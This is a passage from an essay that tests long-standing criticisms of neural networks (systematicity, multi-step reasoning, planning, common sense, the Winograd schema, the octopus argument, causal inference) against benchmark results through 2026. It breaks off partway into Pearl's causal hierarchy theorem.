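Chollet's view of language models has changed. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they were an off-ramp on the road to AGI. He thought they stored and recombined patterns from their training text, so making them larger would give them more patterns without making them better at problems unlike those in the training data. After o3's result that December, he accepted that a model could adapt to new tasks. In 2025 he said his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

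Scaling up pretraining was not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-1, so part of his earlier claim has held up. The foundation's paper reports that the latest base models, which answer without first reasoning at length, still did poorly on the test in March 2026. But the models that now succeed are language models with further training in reasoning, so language models were not the detour he had described.

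In spring 2026, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid rise in scores on version 3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within months. ARC Prize's September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI. The post explains that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

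Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test focused on inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Earlier tests in the series used tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines, and Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such tasks. If the new test requires ideas that few people have, failing it won't show that a machine lacks an ability most people have.

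Critics have restated the limit on transfer. General-purpose models do many tasks that once needed separate networks, and Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful player. Critics now want to see models invent things and learn in open-ended settings that developers have not prepared them for. The ARC-AGI scores do not measure either ability.

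## Rules, composition and multi-step reasoning

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules of each game. An older complaint about neural networks was that they could not reliably use general rules to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositionality. For example, someone who learns the made-up verb "to dax" can follow the instruction "dax twice and then walk" without having heard it before.

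### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The classic version of this complaint dates from 1988 and concerns people rather than machines. Connectionism, the theory that the mind works like a neural network, was gaining support among psychologists. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that it left a basic fact about thought unexplained. Any English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They used the term systematicity for this property, in which the ability to handle some combinations comes with the ability to handle others made of the same parts. Memorising a phrase book doesn't produce it, because a tourist can learn one page and know nothing of the next.

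Their argument goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. If thoughts have parts, and the mind handles them according to how those parts fit together, systematicity is just what one would expect.
3. A neural network does not guarantee systematicity. It may have it or lack it.
4. So networks alone do not explain thought.

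The third step depends on how different machines draw a simple inference. A classical computer can follow the rule "from P and Q, write P" for any two statements, because the symbol for P is part of the longer expression. In the simple network that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first unit switch on the second. Getting from "C and D" to "C" takes different units and another connection, so a network could easily make one inference and not the other.

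They also considered a fix in which units stand for roles, such as "John acts" or "Mary is acted on". The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate six units: one each for John acting, Bill acting, Mary being acted on, Sally being acted on, loving, and hating. But the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would activate the same six. More specific units, such as "John acts by loving Mary", would distinguish the two thoughts, but the network would need roughly as many units as there are sentences in the language.

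Saying that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity is much weaker than saying that a network cannot be systematic, since the right training may still make it so. Fodor and Pylyshyn encouraged the stronger reading by concluding that "the mind cannot be, in its general structure, a Connectionist network". Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many ways of giving networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the dilemma Fodor and Pylyshyn posed for such attempts, in which a network either lacks structured representations, and so only associates things and explains little of thought, or has them and merely implements a symbol system.

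That dilemma matters to psychology, but it affects how soon general AI might arrive only if networks turn out to be unsystematic in practice. If a network composes correctly, an engineer has no reason to care whether it is "merely" implementing something else. Finding out whether networks are systematic takes experiments.

### Jumping around left

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, supplied the best-known experiments. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. One of the commands is "jump opposite left after walk around left":

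- "After" means that the second half of the command comes first.
- "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
- "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.

The correct answer is those eleven actions in that order. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 recurrent network designs on part of SCAN and tested it on the rest. A recurrent network processes a command one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the words so far.

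| Commands kept back for the test | Best design's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the network had also been trained on every combination of the other verbs, so its training data showed what "twice" and "around" do. It handled "turn left" because the action LTURN occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action JUMP occurred only when the whole command was "jump". A learner who had grasped the rule would not have needed examples of "jump" in combination with other words, but the network improved gradually as they were added. After training on eight such combinations, a network got 38.3% of the others right,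 and after 32 it got 88.4%.

One network failed at "jump right and turn left" even though it correctly carried out the longer command "jump right and turn left twice". In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni included "I am daxy" and its French equivalent 1,000 times in a network's training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight other sentences containing "daxy", but it got all eight right with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

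These results are good evidence for the third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since similar networks composed one verb well and another hardly at all. They don't rule out that other networks could do better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes follow-up work in which convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, composed better than recurrent ones, although their errors were still unsystematic.

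In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn general rules if they trained in many environments with similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they showed that this works by training a network on a constantly changing stream of compositional tasks. In each task, the network saw a few examples of how invented words were used and then had to interpret new combinations. Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them was useless, and training favoured working out the meanings and combining them. They concluded that a network trained in this way can be as systematic as people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports a similar result with combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples.

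The 2023 result shows that neural networks can be systematic, but not that they are guaranteed to be, because the ability came from the choice of training tasks. Language models get similar practice from ordinary text.

### Writing the steps down

Long problems need more than composition, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation before answering. If it writes out intermediate results, which researchers call a chain of thought, they become part of its input and later steps can use them. For example, to multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 1,692.

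Written steps also weaken another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They pointed out that a classical computer gains memory when someone adds tape, while a network needs extra units, which change the machine. They inferred that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory". A model that writes out its reasoning can expand its memory, up to the length of its context window, without changing its network. The text is outside the network, but Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that people also do better with pencil and paper, and took this as a sign that limited memory hides an ability people have.

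Good examples of worked reasoning are scarce and expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoids this difficulty, because the model produces its own attempts. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025, showed that a model trained this way could match OpenAI's o1.

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. They often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

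pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% is very useful, even though the model could already find the solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without long reasoning, allowing both the same total number of tokens. Both did about equally well on an established set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models did better on a 2024 competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. The newer problems may have needed better reasoning, or fewer of their answers may have leaked into the training data. People found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one, which favours the second explanation.

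### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, did not think competition problems could settle the matter. They turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one notch at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. The minimum number of moves M therefore follows

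M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

On easy versions of the puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium versions. On hard versions, the accuracy of both fell to near zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved the five-disc tower almost every time but began to fail at eight discs.

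Two other findings seemed more damaging. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models produced less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt contained the solution algorithm and they only had to follow it.

The dispute that followed was partly about output length. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. Shojaee and colleagues had allowed outputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

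| Discs | Moves needed | Tokens needed for the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the 15-disc solution within the token limit. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves instead, they nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. But he accepted that the limit can't explain the failures at eight discs. He suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and cited one that declined to continue "to avoid making this too long".

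In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that models usually make an illegal move well before the list of moves gets long. With eight discs, the first error came around move 40 of 255. They also removed towers of more than 12 discs from the experiment. They rejected programs as answers for the same reason a teacher who sets integration by hand doesn't accept software. That is fair if the question is whether a model can carry out a procedure itself, but less fair if the question is whether it understands the puzzle. Even a correct program is weak evidence of understanding, though, because textbooks contain many programs for this puzzle.

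The second complaint was about River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle can be solved only with five pairs or fewer. Shojaee and colleagues had included larger versions and counted every answer to them as a failure. They later dropped those versions, but pointed out that models also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

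In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length no longer mattered, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty depended much more on how few solutions a puzzle had than on its size.

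The collapse was therefore real for the models of 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports it in models from that year, across nine kinds of puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the Hanoi failures to small random errors that add up over a long solution, because accuracy falls along the curve this explanation predicts. Shojaee and colleagues had found that the collapse persisted when they removed the randomness from a model's choice of tokens, but a model can still make mistakes without that randomness.

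Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that the limit is not fixed. They completed a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each request to a small model covered just one move, and the system repeated the request until one answer led its rivals by k votes. If the model gives the right move with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong move, the vote chooses correctly with probability

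1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

When each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million. But people decided how to divide the task, and ordinary software coordinated the steps. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out the individual steps of a very long procedure, but it doesn't show that the model can organise one.

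### Planning with the names removed

Planning is a fairer test than a long list of Hanoi moves, because the solver has to find the solution as well as write it down. A planning problem gives a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, such as loading a package or driving a truck to the next city. The answer is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Several influential studies had found that language models could not solve even simple planning problems reliably.

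Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new planning problems in eight domains. The problems were far larger than those in PlanBench, the usual test for language models, with up to 477 blocks in the block-stacking problems compared with PlanBench's maximum of five. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions by explicit rules.

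| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training in reasoning. The random names lowered the best models' performance less, as one would expect if those models relied more on a problem's structure and less on its wording.

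Some of Gemini's success may still come from familiarity with the domains. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight despite the random names, for example by identifying a grid with boxes to push as the video game Sokoban. But on the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the random names. It also did much worse than the best planner on some domains. In one about planetary rovers, it solved 16 problems and the planner solved 31. The planners had half an hour per problem on an ordinary processor and often needed only seconds, while the models used vastly more computation. Corrêa and colleagues also did not require the shortest plan, a harder task at which classical planners are still far ahead.

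### Mathematics in 2026

The Apple paper's title suggests that reasoning models only appear to think. The following year's mathematical results are hard to reconcile with that. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43.

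Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But these errors explain little of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly.

Problems with known answers are still easier for AI than research. In one run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That 3% success rate is far below the 97.6% on problems with known answers, though the open problems had no worked solutions for it to imitate. Mathematicians have studied some of Erdős's problems much more than others, so solving one may or may not be a major achievement.

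FrontierMath checks the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. A proof written in the formal language Lean rules this out because a computer can check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. People still have to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the intended theorem.

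### Whether tools vindicate Marcus

Gary Marcus has argued since long before the deep-learning boom that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, and he now believes the industry has proved him right. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claims that leading developers have quietly moved towards such hybrids after years of disparaging them. Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that the spread of harnesses and symbolic tools was "absolute vindication". In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and see persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models.

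He makes a good case that hybrids are useful. A Python interpreter and a proof checker are symbolic systems in his sense, and they are reliable in a way that a network isn't. Python adds a column of a million numbers correctly every time. A proof checker can verify a plausible argument, so mathematicians can rely on it without trusting the model that wrote it. AlphaGo also combined networks with explicit search, so anyone who in 2016 credited its success to networks alone was mistaken.

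His case is weaker if he means that networks cannot reason without such help. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched specialised planners without using any tools. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a system built around formal planning. The system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench, bringing it to 100% on three of four sets of problems. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

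The word "hybrid" also covers very different designs. By 2020 Marcus was asking for large stores of symbolic knowledge, mechanisms for reasoning over them, and detailed internal models of the world. Developers mostly trained networks to use existing software. The network selects what to calculate, writes the program and interprets the result. People use calculators too, and this doesn't prove that they can't do arithmetic. If any model with a calculator is a hybrid, almost no outcome could have counted against Marcus's view.

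Even if the critics had been completely right, their case would not have supported a distant date for general AI. Programming languages and proof checkers existed before they wrote. If networks lacked only these tools, developers just had to connect them to a capable network, which took a few years. Marcus's list of defects could support a long wait only if at least one of them was hard to repair.

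Progress since 2017 has partly answered the criticism that networks cannot compose and reason by rules. Models now combine familiar parts in new ways, plan as well as specialised programs on many problems, and solve very hard mathematics. But in puzzle experiments published as late as April 2026, they still failed at long sequences of simple moves that a short program completes without error.

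## Common sense and the meaning of sentences

Ordinary language leaves out most of the facts that matter, whereas a planning problem lists them all, down to which truck is in which city. Critics of machine learning used "common sense" to mean the unstated knowledge of objects, people and situations that language presupposes. For example, anyone who hears "I took an umbrella because of the forecast" knows that umbrellas keep off rain, though the speaker never mentions rain. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus credits John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with being the first to identify this difficulty, in 1959.

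### Why common sense seemed out of reach of data

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in 2015 that machines would struggle to learn common sense from data. In one of their examples, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass after finding a dead cockroach in it. Everyone knows this, but hardly anyone writes it down, and the robot may need to know it only once. Davis and Marcus suspected that much of common sense consists of such rare cases. If so, a program that collects facts from text will progress quickly at first and then slow down, because the remaining facts are increasingly rare.

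Programs of the time fitted that description. One that gathered facts from the web had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" by June 2015 and none of "poem". Google Translate chose the right German verb for "The electrician is working" and for "The telephone is working", since it had often seen each noun close to its matching verb. When Davis and Marcus put a few words between the noun and the verb, it swapped the two verbs, using the one for "functioning properly" with the electrician and the one for "labouring" with the telephone.

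They also doubted that a program could tell how widely a fact applies. A pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. A nail likewise leaves a hole in wood, but the hole a pin makes in water fills at once. People could never finish writing a separate rule for every material, and a single rule would be wrong for some of them.

These objections are strong against programs that store facts one by one, but weaker against a network that predicts text. Such a network may handle the cockroach example correctly by combining what it has learned about insects, dirt and drinks, even if no text describes that exact scene. In 2015 nobody knew whether networks could do this, and Davis and Marcus doubted that any single method would be enough.

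### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known test of common sense came from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. Levesque named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to:

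- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. Both sentences report that the trophy is bigger than the space in the suitcase. "Too large" describes the thing that would have to be smaller for the trophy to fit, which must be the trophy, because a smaller suitcase would make matters worse. "Too small" describes the thing that would have to be bigger, which must be the suitcase. People work this out without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

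Levesque expected word statistics to fail because the two sentences have the same grammar and nearly the same words, and both trophies and suitcases can be large or small. His rules excluded pairs with an easy clue. They excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences and is right about exactly one, so its expected score is 50%. People score about 92%.

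### Etzioni's question to Alexa

Oren Etzioni's trophy question to Alexa was a version of this schema. In the 2020 essay that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces, he drew a conclusion about superintelligence directly from Alexa's failure, writing that AI which cannot work out what "it" refers to hardly seems "poised to take over the world".

That inference fails because Alexa, which matched requests to a list of routines, did not represent the AI of its day. Three months before the essay appeared, researchers at Etzioni's own institute had used a language model to score 90.1% on Levesque's test. Choosing between two nouns is easier than answering Etzioni's open question, "What should I do?", so their model might not have given him useful advice either. But he blamed Alexa's failure on the pronoun, and by then other systems could usually resolve such pronouns.

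### How the test fell

In the only formal contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 related pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. The table gives later scores on the standard set of 273 sentences and on WinoGrande, a harder set that the Allen Institute team released in 2019.

| Date | System | Standard set | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus web searches | 57.1% | |
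| 2018 | Small language model | 63.7% | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 70.7% | |
| May 2019 | BERT (Google), tuned on similar sentences | 72.5% | |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook), tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI), no tuning | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN (Allen Institute), tuned on several tests | | 91.3% |
| | People | about 92% | 94% |

WinoGrande's designers paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences. An algorithm then removed those that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns, which left 12,282. The test went unsolved for about two years. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of its sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the reader had to work out which of the two "were square", although the sentence had already said so.

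Machines went from scoring little better than guessing to scoring nearly as well as humans in just over three years, although in 2016 the reasoning this required had seemed far beyond the technology of the time.

### What the test's own designers concluded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped build the test, wrote the review of its defeat with Marcus and two others. They concluded that Levesque's test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately measure common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting that the test would attract clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

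One problem was that some sentences allowed shortcuts. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences contained a clue of the kind Levesque wanted to exclude. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often talk of repairing roofs and rarely of repairing trees, so a program can correctly identify "it" as the roof without understanding the accident.

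In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such clues. They deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody could answer these sensibly, but a RoBERTa model tuned on WinoGrande still chose the right noun 61% of the time. They also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

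The model got 10.3% of single sentences wrong, and Elazar and colleagues report that it got both sentences right in 79.4% of pairs. It therefore failed 20.6% of pairs, exactly twice the single-sentence error rate, which is possible only if each mistake fell in a different pair. So the model never got both sentences of a pair wrong. In every pair it failed, it chose the same noun both times, as a program would if it ignored the changed word. In the other four-fifths of pairs, it changed its answer when the word changed, which a fixed preference for one noun can't explain.

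Published answers were another problem. The sentences had been on the web for years, and Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text included some of them. When they tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model without tuning and under the stricter scoring, all performed at chance. They inferred that the tuned models had learned much of their skill from the WinoGrande training sentences. Kocijan and colleagues accept this for tuned models but point out that it doesn't cover models such as GPT-3, which did well without tuning.

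The review's main lesson is that designers shouldn't assume a machine must solve a task the way people do. That is right, and it means a pass proves little. Still, anyone who counted the failures of 2016 against machines has to give the successes of 2019 some weight. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing the test with broader tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. People now use general-purpose models for both every day.

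### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more basic objection, which would hold even if a model passed every test of this kind. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation M between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I,

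where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. A model trained only on text sees members of E and never sees what they are paired with. Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

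In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus can manage small talk. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply plausibly by praising the idea, even though it doesn't know what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are and has seen no similar exchange to copy.

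One reply is that text carries a good deal of information about the world, because people mostly write things that make sense. William Merrill and colleagues formalized this idea in 2021. They proved that a learner can work out from true statements alone which expressions mean the same thing, if every expression keeps its value in all contexts. Without that condition, the task can be impossible for any program. English doesn't meet the condition, since "it" can refer to a trophy or a suitcase depending on the sentence, so the proof gives some support both to this reply and to the argument it answers.

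In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. From the network's internal activity they could tell which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Training on form, in this case the lists of moves, had therefore produced a model of the board. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that the moves of a game fully determine the board, whereas no amount of text fully determines what coconuts are like.

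The argument also no longer describes the leading models. Bender and Koller limited it to models trained only on form, and they accepted that code paired with test results contains more than form. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and reward them for writing code that runs correctly.

The octopus story combines two claims, that the octopus doesn't understand the word "bear" and that it gives useless advice about bears. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced nonsense, but today's chatbots answer it sensibly. So the claim about advice was wrong for emergencies that people have written about at length. The claim about understanding may still be right, because good advice doesn't prove understanding if understanding is defined to require contact with the world. But that claim has little bearing on when general AI will arrive. Brooks's distinction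 between performance and competence matters to forecasts only where a lack of competence eventually causes failures.

### Everyday questions since 2025

If models lack common sense, rewording a question should expose it. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. They did the same for samples of 100 sentences from Levesque's test, whose answers are public, and from a part of WinoGrande whose answers its designers never released. A model that guessed would score 50% on average.

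| Model | Levesque's test, original | Reworded | WinoGrande, unreleased answers | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 88% | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 86% | 58% | 73% | 64% |
| OPT 66B (Meta) | 82% | 58% | 71% | 52% |

These models lost 22 to 28 points on the public sentences and 9 to 19 on the unreleased ones. The larger loss on the public sentences suggests that the models had memorised some of them, and Gevers and colleagues cite a count that found 58% of the public test's sentences in one large collection of training text. Memorisation can't explain the losses on the unreleased sentences, but the method may account for some of them. Rewording also changed how the researchers calculated the score, and their three annotators unanimously accepted only 85 of 100 sampled rewordings. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and had no training in long reasoning,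 so the results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

Stronger models have still gotten trick questions wrong. SimpleBench, released in late 2024, contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. One asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan after several minutes. The answer is obviously none, but the question includes numbers that invite a calculation. People averaged about 84%. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 42%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. The remaining gap was weak support for a forecast that superintelligence is decades away.

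Etzioni's own warning sign was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which chatbots have offered the public since ChatGPT. In an October 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, he said that the warning signs, which he called canaries, had not yet appeared. He also said he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including its essay, and chat about films and the weather only if the program did well. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. Those scores don't cover the essay, and Etzioni also wanted the program to make the same mistakes as people. Even so, his warning sign has appeared by the standard he set in 2020.

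The criticism that machines lack common sense is now only partly true. Models can supply the unstated knowledge that ordinary conversation needs, including knowledge that Alexa lacked. But as late as November 2025, the best models still did worse than people on everyday questions written to mislead.

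## Telling causes from correlations

Part of common sense is knowing what causes what. People know that umbrellas appear when it rains, but that banning them would not keep the streets dry. One of Marcus's ten concerns was that deep learning does not inherently separate causes from correlations. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a stronger claim, supported by mathematics, that a system that learns only by fitting data cannot tell the two apart, however much data it gets.

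### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

- Seeing is about what one fact suggests about another. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases in which x holds.
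- Doing is about what happens when someone changes something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x in every case and overrides whatever would normally have determined it.
- Imagining is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

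A barometer illustrates the difference between observing a low reading and causing one. A storm is likely when the reading is low, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

According to Pearl, answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. A shop's old sales records alone can't show what doubling the price would do, because the shop may have raised prices only when demand was already strong.

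### Which kidney treatment works better

A 1986 British study compared two ways of removing kidney stones, open surgery (A) and a keyhole operation (B). The table gives the number of successes.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

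Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the patients who got A had them, compared with 23% of those who got B. The overall figures therefore compare two different groups of patients as well as two treatments.

Let z stand for stone size. The success rate among the patients who happened to get A is

P(success | A) = Σ P(success | A, z) · P(z | A) = 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 ≈ 0.78.

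To estimate what would happen if every patient got A, an analyst keeps the success rates for each stone size but weights them by how common each size is among all 700 patients. Of these, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

P(success | do(A)) = Σ P(success | A, z) · P(z) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83.

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78.

So A is the better treatment if stone size is the only thing that affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. That condition is an assumption about causes, and nothing in the 700 records can confirm it. The same numbers could support the opposite decision if the rows of the table recorded mild or severe bleeding after the operation instead of stone size. Bleeding is a result of the treatment, so adjusting for it would hide part of what the treatment does. If nothing influenced both the choice of treatment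 and the outcome, the unadjusted figures would be the right ones, and B would be better.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this problem is almost universal. They assume that a structural causal model generates the data. Such a model has one rule for each variable v:

v ← f(direct causes of v, u),

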